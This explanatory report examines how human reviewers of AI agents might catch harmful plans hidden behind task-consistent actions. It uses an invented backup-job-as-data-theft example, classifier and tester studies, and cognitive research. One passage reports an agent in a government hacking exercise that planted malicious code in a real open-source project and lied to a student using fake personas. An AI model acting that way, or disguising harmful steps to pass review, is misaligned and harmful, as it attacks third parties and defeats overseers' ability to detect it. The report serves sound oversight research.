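# Training reviewers to consider alternative plans behind an AI agent's action

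## Why would a reviewer need to imagine another plan behind an agent's action?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out a job in many steps. A person describes the job in ordinary language, and the agent decides which files to open, which commands to run and which outside services to contact. An agent that goes wrong can delete a folder or send money, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would, so developers have built in points at which a person can check it. A reviewer is anyone who approves, rejects or audits what an agent does. Often this is the user who handed over the job and wants it finished, rather than a specialist.

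Much of this checking happens through approval prompts, which are requests that a person allow a single action, such as running a command, changing a file or reading an inbox, before the agent takes it. The reviewer reads a line or two and clicks yes or no, normally assuming that the job the agent was given explains the action. Usually it does. But a harmful plan can consist entirely of steps that the job would also explain, and a reviewer who checks each step against the job will then approve all of them. One proposed remedy is to train or prompt reviewers to ask what other plan would produce the same action.

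### Checking an action against the task

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, then surveyed 115 practitioners about the patterns they had found. Of the 107 who reached the permissions questions, 67.3% said they are less likely to grant a request that does not align with the task. One interviewee would probably allow anything that "makes sense for the task it's supposed to do" and decline what seemed unrelated. Among respondents, 98.1% are more comfortable with read-only requests, and 76.6% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

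These are self-reports, but the rule they describe is sensible. If an agent asks for the payroll database halfway through a formatting job, a reviewer should refuse, and one who follows the rule will. The rule also takes little effort, because people can judge in a few seconds whether an action fits the task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list what a conscientious approver would otherwise have to keep in mind: the agent's goals, its multi-step plan, its current state and everything it has already done. They argue that current interfaces do little to help with this.

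In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the day's goals required. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action. Thirty of them let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the task did not include a call. Only 12 let it read private messages, and only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Many travellers would welcome the phone call, so its approval shouldn't be counted as a missed harm. But the results suggest that people forgive an action for exceeding the task when it seems to help with the task. Anyone designing a harmful sequence of steps would therefore want each step to seem as helpful as the phone call.

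People engage more with an agent's whole plan than with single actions, but seeing the plan doesn't remove the need to imagine another. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be disagreements about how to do the job rather than signs of suspicion. The plan is also the agent's own account of what it will do, and Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat such a plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later behaviour. An agent following a harmful plan could present a harmless one, and the reviewer would then judge every later step against the harmless plan.

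### One movement under several descriptions

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) describes a human version of this difficulty. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, reprints her example. A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house's drinking water. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow, deadly poison. The people in the house lead a murderous state, and the poisoner has told the man about the poison and the good that may follow from their deaths. Anscombe asks what the man is doing as his arm goes up and down.

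In Anscombe's example, a man moving his arm is also pumping water, replenishing the house's supply and poisoning the inhabitants. His arm casts an odd shadow on a rockery, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. These can all be true descriptions of a single action, and he may be acting intentionally under some of them and not others. To find out which, Anscombe asks "Why are you doing that?" of each description. If he answers "I didn't know I was", he isn't acting intentionally under that description, which is presumably the case for the shadow. If he gives a reason, it often supplies the next description. He moves his arm because he is pumping, and he pumps because he is filling the cistern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* calls this means-end sequence the order of intention.

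A second man at the same pump who doesn't know about the poison would move his arm in exactly the same way. Watching the arm isn't enough to tell the two men apart, because they differ in what they know and why they are pumping. An approval prompt gives a reviewer roughly the arm's movement and a caption that reads "pumping water", which is true of both men.

According to *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004), Anscombe thought that we can usually tell what people are up to by watching them, and that what a person actually does is the first thing to examine when asking about intention. But the movement of the arm is too small a part of what is going on. Somebody who had tested the water, or overheard the conversation with the poisoner, would be much better placed to tell what the man intended. Likewise, a reviewer of an AI agent may well need to look at more than the step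 on the screen, but does not need to read a mind.

Asking the agent why it acted is of limited help. Anscombe imagines a man who knowingly pumps poisoned water saying that he didn't care about the poison and was "only doing my job of pumping". She questions whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so. An AI agent's explanation deserves at least as much caution because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, the reasoning an agent displays may not reflect what drove its actions. The reviewer doesn't need to decide whether an agent has intentions in Anscombe's sense. A harmful sequence might come from the model itself, or from instructions that an outsider has hidden in a file the agent reads (prompt injection). In either case, the reviewer wants to know which larger sequence the current step belongs to.

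### The backup job

Suppose a company makes a nightly backup, a copy of its data to use if a machine fails. An employee asks an agent to move the backup job to a new server. The agent reads a configuration file, creates an account with write access, silences a noisy alert and schedules a copy to a new storage location. Each step produces an approval prompt.

| Step | If the agent is moving the backup | If the agent is stealing the data |
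|---|---|---|
| Reads a configuration file | It needs to know which folders the job copies, and when | It learns where the company keeps its most valuable data |
| Creates an account with write access | The job needs a login to save files on the new server | The login will still work after the move, for whoever holds the password |
| Silences a noisy alert | The alert fires every night because the old server has stopped reporting | The alert would fire when a large amount of data leaves the network |
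| Schedules a copy to a new storage location | The backup will live there from now on | An outsider controls the location |

The theft is an alternative plan, meaning a different and possibly harmful sequence of steps and aims that would also produce the observed actions. A reviewer who asks whether a backup move calls for each step will answer yes all four times. The reviewer may read the request to create an account more slowly than the request to open a file, but that changes little if the question is still whether the job needs an account, because it does. Backups are also unusually good cover for theft, since their purpose is to copy everything of value to another place.

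A reviewer could tell the two plans apart by finding out who owns the storage location, what the alert watches for, and whether the account can write anywhere besides the backup folder. A prompt might contain none of this, and a reviewer who has only the backup in mind has no particular reason to look for it. The best argument for imagining another plan, in this case the theft, is that the reviewer then knows which facts to check.

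A weakness of this argument is that people can invent a harmful plan to fit almost any action, and nearly every agent that appears to be moving a backup job really is moving one. So the fact that a harmful plan fits an agent's steps is very little evidence that the agent is following it. A reviewer who forgets this will delay a lot of legitimate work.

### What stands in the way, and three proposed remedies

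A reviewer who thinks only of the backup shows confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, read and weigh evidence so that it fits what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) describes it as handling evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". In the example, the reviewer gets the backup hypothesis from the job itself. They look up whether backup jobs need accounts but not who owns the storage. They take the word "noisy" as a reason to silence the alert, though an alert can also be noisy because something is wrong.

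Reviewers can go wrong for reasons other than confirmation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) study how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their paper, *Confirmation bias*, distinguishes that bias from automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Reviewers also get tired. Someone who has clicked through 50 prompts since lunch may have no theory about the agent at all, and most of the paid testers in Anthropic's own study approved dangerous commands that were not subtle. Practice in imagining alternative plans is aimed at people who read the prompt but draw the wrong conclusion, so it can do little for people who have stopped reading.

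People now approve fewer routine actions by hand. In August 2026 Anthropic began to make an automated check the default in Claude Code, so software decides on most actions and people decide when the check cannot make progress. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, and the backup job could easily be one of those. If fewer decisions reach a person and more of them matter, it becomes more practical to read each one more slowly and with more suspicion.

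The least demanding remedy is the consider-the-opposite prompt, an instruction to give reasons why one's current judgment might be wrong. Before approving the storage location, the reviewer would have to write down why it might not be a backup location. Recchia and colleagues trace the idea that considering alternatives can reduce confirmation bias to 1984 work by Lord and colleagues.

Intelligence analysts have a more laborious procedure called the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The reviewer lists several explanations, uses a matrix to rate how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. For the backup job, two of the columns would be "moving the backup" and "stealing the data".

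The third remedy is to have an AI write an adversarial reading for the reviewer, which is an account of how an action could serve a harmful plan. The reviewer then only has to judge whether the suggestion is plausible, rather than think of the theft unaided. Recchia and colleagues tested a similar method by showing people AI-written arguments for both possible answers to a question before asking them to choose.

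### Better detection or more friction

Judging any of these remedies requires three numbers. The hit rate is the share of harmful actions or plans that reviewers flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that they flag. The base rate is the share of everything under review that is harmful.

In another invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 backup moves, 10 of which conceal a theft, a base rate of 1%. The reviewer flags six of the thefts and 99 of the 990 honest jobs. That is a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of only 10%, but 99 of the 105 flags are false. The reviewer then takes a course in imagining alternative plans and checks a similar batch. This time they flag eight of the thefts and 198 of the honest jobs, so they catch two more thefts but also hold up 99 more people who were doing nothing wrong.

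A reviewer who catches more thefts may have become better at telling theft from backup, or may only object more readily. The hit rate alone cannot show which, because a reviewer who flagged everything would have a perfect one. Researchers therefore separate sensitivity, how well a person tells harmful from harmless cases, from the response criterion, how much suspicion the person needs before flagging anything. The central question about all three remedies is whether they improve sensitivity or merely add friction, meaning more suspicion and delay for harmful and harmless work alike.

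No known experiment has trained reviewers of AI agents in these methods and then counted what they caught. Most of the evidence comes from intelligence analysts, forensic experts, students and people taking advice from AI systems, so applying it to agents means arguing by analogy. The analogy is imperfect in at least one respect, because an analyst may spend days on a single question, while the person reviewing the backup job has a yes-or-no button and may well have another prompt waiting.

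## How often do reviewers catch harmful agent actions, and what tips them off?

Reviewers without special training miss many harmful actions, even when the danger is plainly visible. The best evidence comes from the study Anthropic ran before making an automated check the default in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built only for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

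The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It passes each proposed action to a classifier, a program that decides which actions may go ahead. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude Code usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to ordinary approval prompts.

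Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

These results give little sign that a person and a program miss different things and so could cover for each other. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

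The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Tiredness or boredom could explain this decline, but tiredness can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start of a session.

These figures may not hold for people at work. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have reckoned, correctly, that nothing could go wrong in a practice environment. Someone whose own files were at stake might well do better than 13.6%. On the other hand, the command was openly dangerous, so a tester who read it could recognise the danger without working out what it was for. None of the four steps in the backup example would look dangerous, so a reviewer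 would presumably find them harder to catch, though the study didn't test this.

The announcement also doesn't give a false-alarm rate for either side, so part of auto mode's advantage may come from blocking more readily. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, but that figure counts both justified and mistaken blocks.

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of single requests, compared with 39% of plans. The low rate for single requests is consistent with skimming, but it doesn't show how often people catch harmful actions, because nobody knows how many of the requests were harmful. If almost all of them were safe, as Anthropic thinks likely, approving almost all of them was right. Many actions also never reach a person. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some commands without asking,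 and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

### What the automated check needed to know

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The sample also included only flagged sessions, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of harm across all sessions.

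Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a test that came closer to the problem of a disguised plan. It inserted synthetic attacks, including data theft, into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

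The improvement came mainly from giving the classifier more context. Its input now includes whether a code repository is public, whether a command would discard unsaved work, and which data may go where. An upload to a team's private repository can be routine even if the same upload to a public one would be a leak. In the backup example, the equivalent fact is who owns the new storage location. Telling human reviewers to be suspicious may not help if they don't know who owns it.

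Some actions exceed the task so clearly that a reviewer can catch them by comparing them with the original request. At Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. A reviewer checking the action against the request could have caught it too, if they had known what the role allowed.

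Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test defences against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. This is limited evidence for the check, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, against Anthropic's latest models with no extra safeguards.

### Errors that pass the visible checks

The experiments closest to testing for a disguised plan use programming errors with no visible signs on the screen. The results apply to harmful agents only by analogy, because an error is not a plan. But the reviewer similarly sees work that looks finished and a plausible account of how the agent did it.

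In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail and displayed a comment exposing the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which passed the check but broke a written requirement or failed on an unusual input. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions. Participants were supposed to submit a task only after its check passed, so they could hardly overlook a visible defect.

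Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the reviewers did go beyond the compulsory check, for example by running the code again or asking the agent to look it over. But in 23 of those cases the extra checking was only general, like these examples, and in another five it addressed a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In one task, the agent's code had to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

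The charge and refund are diagnostic evidence, which is much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Participants' main weakness was choosing what to look at. The researchers counted 43 misses, and in 34 of them participants never produced evidence that could expose the defect. When participants did produce such evidence, they recognised the defect 30 times out of 35.

This is encouraging for training reviewers to imagine alternative plans, because someone who has thought of a specific way the code could be wrong knows which test to run. But people who think of the right test may simply know more about programming. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the skill depends on knowledge of the subject, a prompt to think of alternatives may not give reviewers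 that skill.

Participants improved after the researchers showed them their results from the first three tasks, resolving 18 of 35 silent defects compared with 10 of 36 before. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but more of their checks addressed a risk specific to the task. One participant who had unexpectedly failed a task said it "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Learning that they missed something may help reviewers choose better checks, though practice with the tasks could also account for some of the gain. The feedback did not make participants' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

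Any such alertness may not last. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. This evidence is weak, because the second group had only six people and participants overall did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure. If the effect is real, it is discouraging for anyone reviewing agents, because a reviewer will normally see a long run of harmless actions between harmful ones.

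### When the process looks reasonable

Checking is even harder when the method looks sensible and only one detail is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a record of its steps. The agent's mistakes were unintentional, so here too the comparison with a harmful plan is an analogy.

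In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once and could intervene as they liked. The jobs were to put a pizza in an online basket, collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or broke down, person and agent together failed one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts.

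In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find a youth price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. The participants who noticed something odd either did not know what to do about it or did not think it worth the effort.

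The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished job: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written account with links to evidence, and a specification. The specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be right and what the agent had assumed. Participants then judged whether the answer was correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers that participants recognised | Correct answers that they accepted |
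|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of actions | 39% | 92% |
| Account with linked evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The tasks differed from one summary to the next, so some of the gap may come from easier questions. But the participants' explanations support the same conclusion. People who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the process seemed reasonable, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A theft disguised as a backup move would seem logical too, because it follows the same steps as a legitimate one. A flowchart would make those steps clearer to the reviewer, but the steps aren't in dispute.

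In the third study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into the agent's full record and compared this with the standard display. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the standard display and 77% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much. Judging by the reported averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain seems to come from the correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the standard display and none with the new one.

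Participants did find errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, though the size of that rise is very uncertain because there were so few participants.

A likely reason is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when that record was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. A display that relies on the agent's own description of its work could also benefit an agent with a harmful plan, even if the agent did nothing clever.

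Participants in this last study caught only about half of the wrong answers, even though they were explicitly asked "Is this result correct?" and had a soft limit of five minutes to answer. Someone dealing with an approval prompt usually has less time and isn't asked that question.

### A student and two fake accounts

Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch harmful actions, but researchers decide in advance what there is to notice. Real attacks can show what people actually noticed, though the sample is biased because attacks that nobody noticed can't be studied.

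In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running agents through hacking exercises on a simulated network called a cyber range. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, went online to look for a way to complete its exercise. It submitted malicious code as a proposed change to a public software project unrelated to the test, and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it.

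The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) explains that the agent expected a machine inside the exercise to install the altered software automatically, which would let the agent take control of that machine. The agent was mistaken, because no such connection existed between the software and a machine in the exercise.

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching and refusing the code, but someone else had first posted a public warning that the proposed change contained malware. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carries a Reuters interview, identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to after failing to get an internship.

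The agent denied it, then used a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to say the code was clean. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment for handling dangerous software, and used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it. This confirmed his conclusion, and he stood by the warning. The maintainer eventually agreed and rejected the change "for security reasons". It is unknown whether the maintainer would have spotted the malware without him.

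Accounts of the incident conflict on the order of events, and none identifies what first made Demir suspicious. In The Hacker News' version, he tested a suspicious-looking script that the agent had posted elsewhere, and only then warned the maintainer about the proposed change. In SC Media's version, he found the proposed change first and came across the script while investigating. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* credits "a vigilant GitHub user" (GitHub is the site that hosted the project) without explaining what he noticed. He may have seen an odd line of code or been wary of contributions from strangers.

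Either way, he seems to have noticed something that looked wrong before he had a theory about the cause. His theory was partly mistaken, because he took his opponent for a human hacker and could hardly have guessed that it was a program trying to win an exercise. But he only needed to suspect that the code was malicious to know which test to run. This is encouraging for training in alternative plans, since a reviewer may need only a rough idea of the harm to know what to check.

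The test carried some risk because the agent briefly had access to the sandbox where the suspicious user tried the code, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) describes on his weblog. Demir also had no deadline of his own and had time to run the test, but a reviewer with a queue of approval prompts may not have that time.

AISI found out about its agent's behaviour separately. On 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The alert led staff to start reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and they soon found the malicious proposal. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July.

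AISI now plans to have a second model review each action before it runs. The Hacker News notes that AISI expects this to be difficult in hacking exercises, because permitted and forbidden actions both look like attacks. A reviewer who compares each action with the stated task has the same problem, since almost any hostile step fits the task of breaking into a network. The reviewer needs to know whose network the agent is attacking.

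### A slow login

The backdoor in xz, a set of compression tools that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system, shows the same order more clearly. Andres Freund, the engineer who found it, described publicly how he did so. As far as anyone knows, people carried out the attack, so it bears on AI agents only by analogy. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had worked on the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. Other accounts, which many observers believe were fake, had pressed the original maintainer to share control. Offering help and asking for faster releases are normal in such projects, so anyone who judged these steps one at a time had an innocent explanation for each.

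Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, was not reviewing any of this. He wrote to the oss-security mailing list in March 2024 that he had seen odd symptoms on machines running a test version of Debian, a variety of Linux. Remote logins were using a lot of processing power, and a tool that checks how programs use memory had reported errors. A login attempt that used to take about 0.3 seconds was taking about 0.8.

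Freund later explained on social media that he had been measuring small differences in speed and needed the machine to be otherwise idle, so unexplained activity was a nuisance. He traced the processing time to part of xz, became suspicious, and remembered an odd error from automated PostgreSQL tests some weeks earlier. He said the discovery took a lot of coincidences.

Freund therefore noticed an anomaly before he thought of a harmful plan. Many people could have noticed the extra half-second at login and blamed a busy machine or a bad update. Freund had a precise idea of how the system should behave, and he kept looking until he could explain the delay. After he traced it to xz, the possibility of an attack made the old error message relevant. Even then, he first thought that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of the software, until further checking led him to the xz project itself.

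## Can people think of the right alternative plan unaided?

Freund looked for another explanation because a login was slow, and people in experiments also tend to look for one when something doesn't fit. In 1979, Gettys and Fisher studied when people add a new hypothesis to those they already hold. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980), the final report of a three-year project for the US Navy, reports that people mostly did so when new data contradicted their current hypotheses. They also seemed to add a hypothesis only if it was a close rival to the best one they already had. The researchers described this as a search for "leading contenders" rather than for a complete list.

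Both habits would make a disguised plan hard to catch. Every step in the backup example fits a backup move, so nothing prompts the reviewer to look further. If they do think of theft, it will seem much less likely than a backup, and they will probably drop it. They would usually be right to, since nearly all such jobs are legitimate.

### Starting from someone else's explanation

A reviewer also starts with a hypothesis that somebody else supplied, the stated task. Gettys and colleagues tested the effect of such a starting point by asking people to identify an unknown place from a description: most people spend only a short time there, it has unusual smells, and it opens only during business hours. Participants who were first told that a bakery would fit tended to suggest restaurants, fruit stands and flower shops. Those told that a dump would fit leaned towards chemical plants, sewage works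 and public toilets.

An example of the less obvious reading changed people's answers greatly, while an example of the reading they already favoured changed them very little. By analogy, the words "move the backup" may not narrow a reviewer's thinking much, because the steps suggest a backup anyway, but a single suspicious example might widen it a good deal.

The experimenters then asked some participants for a hypothesis that fitted the facts "for another reason". Among those who produced one, the bias from the supplied example practically disappeared. This is close to asking a reviewer what other plan would produce the same action, which takes almost no extra effort. But the result leaves out everyone who couldn't think of another reason, and they are the people who most need help. Participants could also give any other hypothesis that fitted the facts, whereas a reviewer has to think of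 a plan that includes the actual harm.

### Short lists

People produce few hypotheses on their own. In one of the Oklahoma experiments, the researchers chose the three most plausible answers to each problem. They found that 92% of participants thought of at least one, but only about 20% thought of all three. The one hypothesis a reviewer thinks of would presumably be the backup.

Experience helped less than the researchers had expected. Thomas Mehle, one of them, gave written descriptions of faulty cars to expert mechanics and to students who knew something about cars. The mechanics suggested an average of 3.36 causes per problem and the students 3.43. Together, the participants suggested an average of 17.8 causes per problem, so a typical participant thought of about a fifth of them. Mehle could not tell whose causes were more plausible, so the mechanics' suggestions may have been better.

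Another experiment did measure the quality of people's lists. Participants saw courses that a student had taken and listed the subjects the student might be majoring in, and the researchers used 166,858 enrolment records to calculate how likely each subject was. On average, lists from student participants had a 48% chance of containing the right subject, and lists from the university's professional curriculum advisers had a 51% chance. A list of every subject with at least a 2% chance would have reached 89%.

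Expertise may still help a reviewer, despite these results. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that students could attempt, which left out most specialist knowledge. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, where technical knowledge mattered, advanced programmers resolved far more silent defects than beginners. An experienced engineer may well think of better alternative plans than a novice, but probably won't think of all the important ones.

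Asking several people helps, particularly if they don't talk first. On a similar task, one person's list had a 34% chance of containing the right subject. Groups of four who worked together reached 43%, while the combined lists of four people working alone reached 54%. For a high-stakes change, a company could ask reviewers to write down their suspicions separately before they meet.

People also differ in this ability. Gettys and colleagues found that it correlated at 0.51 with scores on a test of thinking up unusual uses for household objects such as a coat hanger, but only weakly with general intelligence and academic achievement.

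### Not noticing what is missing

A short list would be less of a problem if people knew it was short. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Theirs showed why a car might not start. The full version had seven branches, one each for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, mischief, and all other problems.

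One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw versions with three of the six branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each heading they saw. The instructions warned that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Participants who noticed what was missing should have counted all the failures from the deleted branches under "all other problems".

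*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results and those of a repeat with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Participants | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the cut tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
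| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students whose diagram left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches moved only about 16% of those failures to "other". Mechanics moved about 41%, so they too failed to allow for more than half of what was missing. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh given these figures, though only 29 mechanics took part across the two versions.

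A second study replicated the students' results and found that people who saw a fault tree with branches removed thought the overall chance of a car failing to start was lower. This is a reason to be careful with security checklists. A list that includes deleted files and unexpected payments but omits stolen backups could leave a reviewer more confident than no list would.

The experiment asked for estimates, however, not the names of missing branches. A student who put 14% under "other" might have thought of the ignition at once if asked what else could go wrong. In the Oklahoma research, asking people to list further possibilities, or showing them some, reduced but did not eliminate their overconfidence in their initial hypotheses.

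### How memory supplies a hypothesis

*Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment* (Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues, 2008) proposes a computer model that connects these findings. The model, called HyGene (short for hypothesis generation), treats thinking of an explanation as a kind of remembering. *Data Acquisition Dynamics and Hypothesis Generation* (Lange, Thomas and Davelaar) describes how the model works.

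In the model, the facts a person observes act as cues that activate memories of similar episodes. The most strongly activated memories combine into a pattern, which is compared with all the explanations the person knows. Explanations that match the pattern well are more likely to come to mind. They enter a small set of leading contenders, whose size depends on working memory, the limited amount a person can keep in mind at once. The search ends after it has turned up the same explanations too many times. The person then uses only these contenders to judge how likely each explanation is and to decide what to check next.

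A reviewer who sees a request to create an account with write access may remember dozens of honest migrations that needed one, and no thefts. They then consider a backup as a possible plan but not theft, so they check whether the new account works and never ask who owns the storage. If the model is right, telling this reviewer to think harder would achieve little, because they have no theft to remember, but studying a few real cases of theft might help more.

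The number of cues also matters. Gettys and colleagues estimated that people use only two or three pieces of data to think of a hypothesis, then quickly check it against the rest. On average, participants thought of 1.83 hypotheses that failed this check before they thought of one that passed. The check doesn't help detect a disguised plan, because the backup hypothesis is consistent with all four steps.

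Lange and colleagues found that the order of cues can also affect diagnosis. They taught 72 people to diagnose three invented diseases from four symptoms, only one of which helped to tell the diseases apart. Participants were more likely to name the right disease when this symptom came later in the sequence. Reviewers who read an agent's log to the end might therefore give less weight to an informative early step. The evidence is modest, however, and an agent's log can run to hundreds of steps, compared with four symptoms in this study.

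*Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment* (Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues, 2011) later supported one part of HyGene and contradicted another. In two experiments, people judged probabilities while doing something else. Their estimates for separate possibilities added up to too much, and the distraction increased the excess. HyGene predicts this if distracted people compare each possibility with fewer alternatives. In a third experiment, people who were distracted while learning the material later gave higher estimates, which HyGene had not predicted. The number of hypotheses they could think of accounted for this effect. A reviewer who answers prompts during a meeting may therefore feel more certain about the backup because fewer alternatives come to mind.

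### Why spelling out a possibility makes it seem likelier

Once somebody has named an alternative plan, the opposite error becomes possible. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. The judged probability that hypothesis A is true, rather than hypothesis B, is

p(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

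where s is the support for each hypothesis, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. When B is a vague description such as "something else", its support is usually less than the combined support for the possibilities it contains. Listing them separately, or unpacking B, therefore makes B seem more likely and A less likely.

Suppose the backup explanation has support of 9 and "something else" has support of 1. The reviewer is 90% sure of the backup explanation. A colleague then points out that "something else" could mean theft, sabotage or a mistyped storage address. Each of these now has support of 1, so the reviewer's confidence drops to 9/12, or 75%, although they have learned nothing new about the agent.

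Doctors show the same effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", which they put at 50% on average. The other half had a list that also named three diagnoses, including appendicitis, that the shorter list left under "none of the above". They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Their average estimate for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

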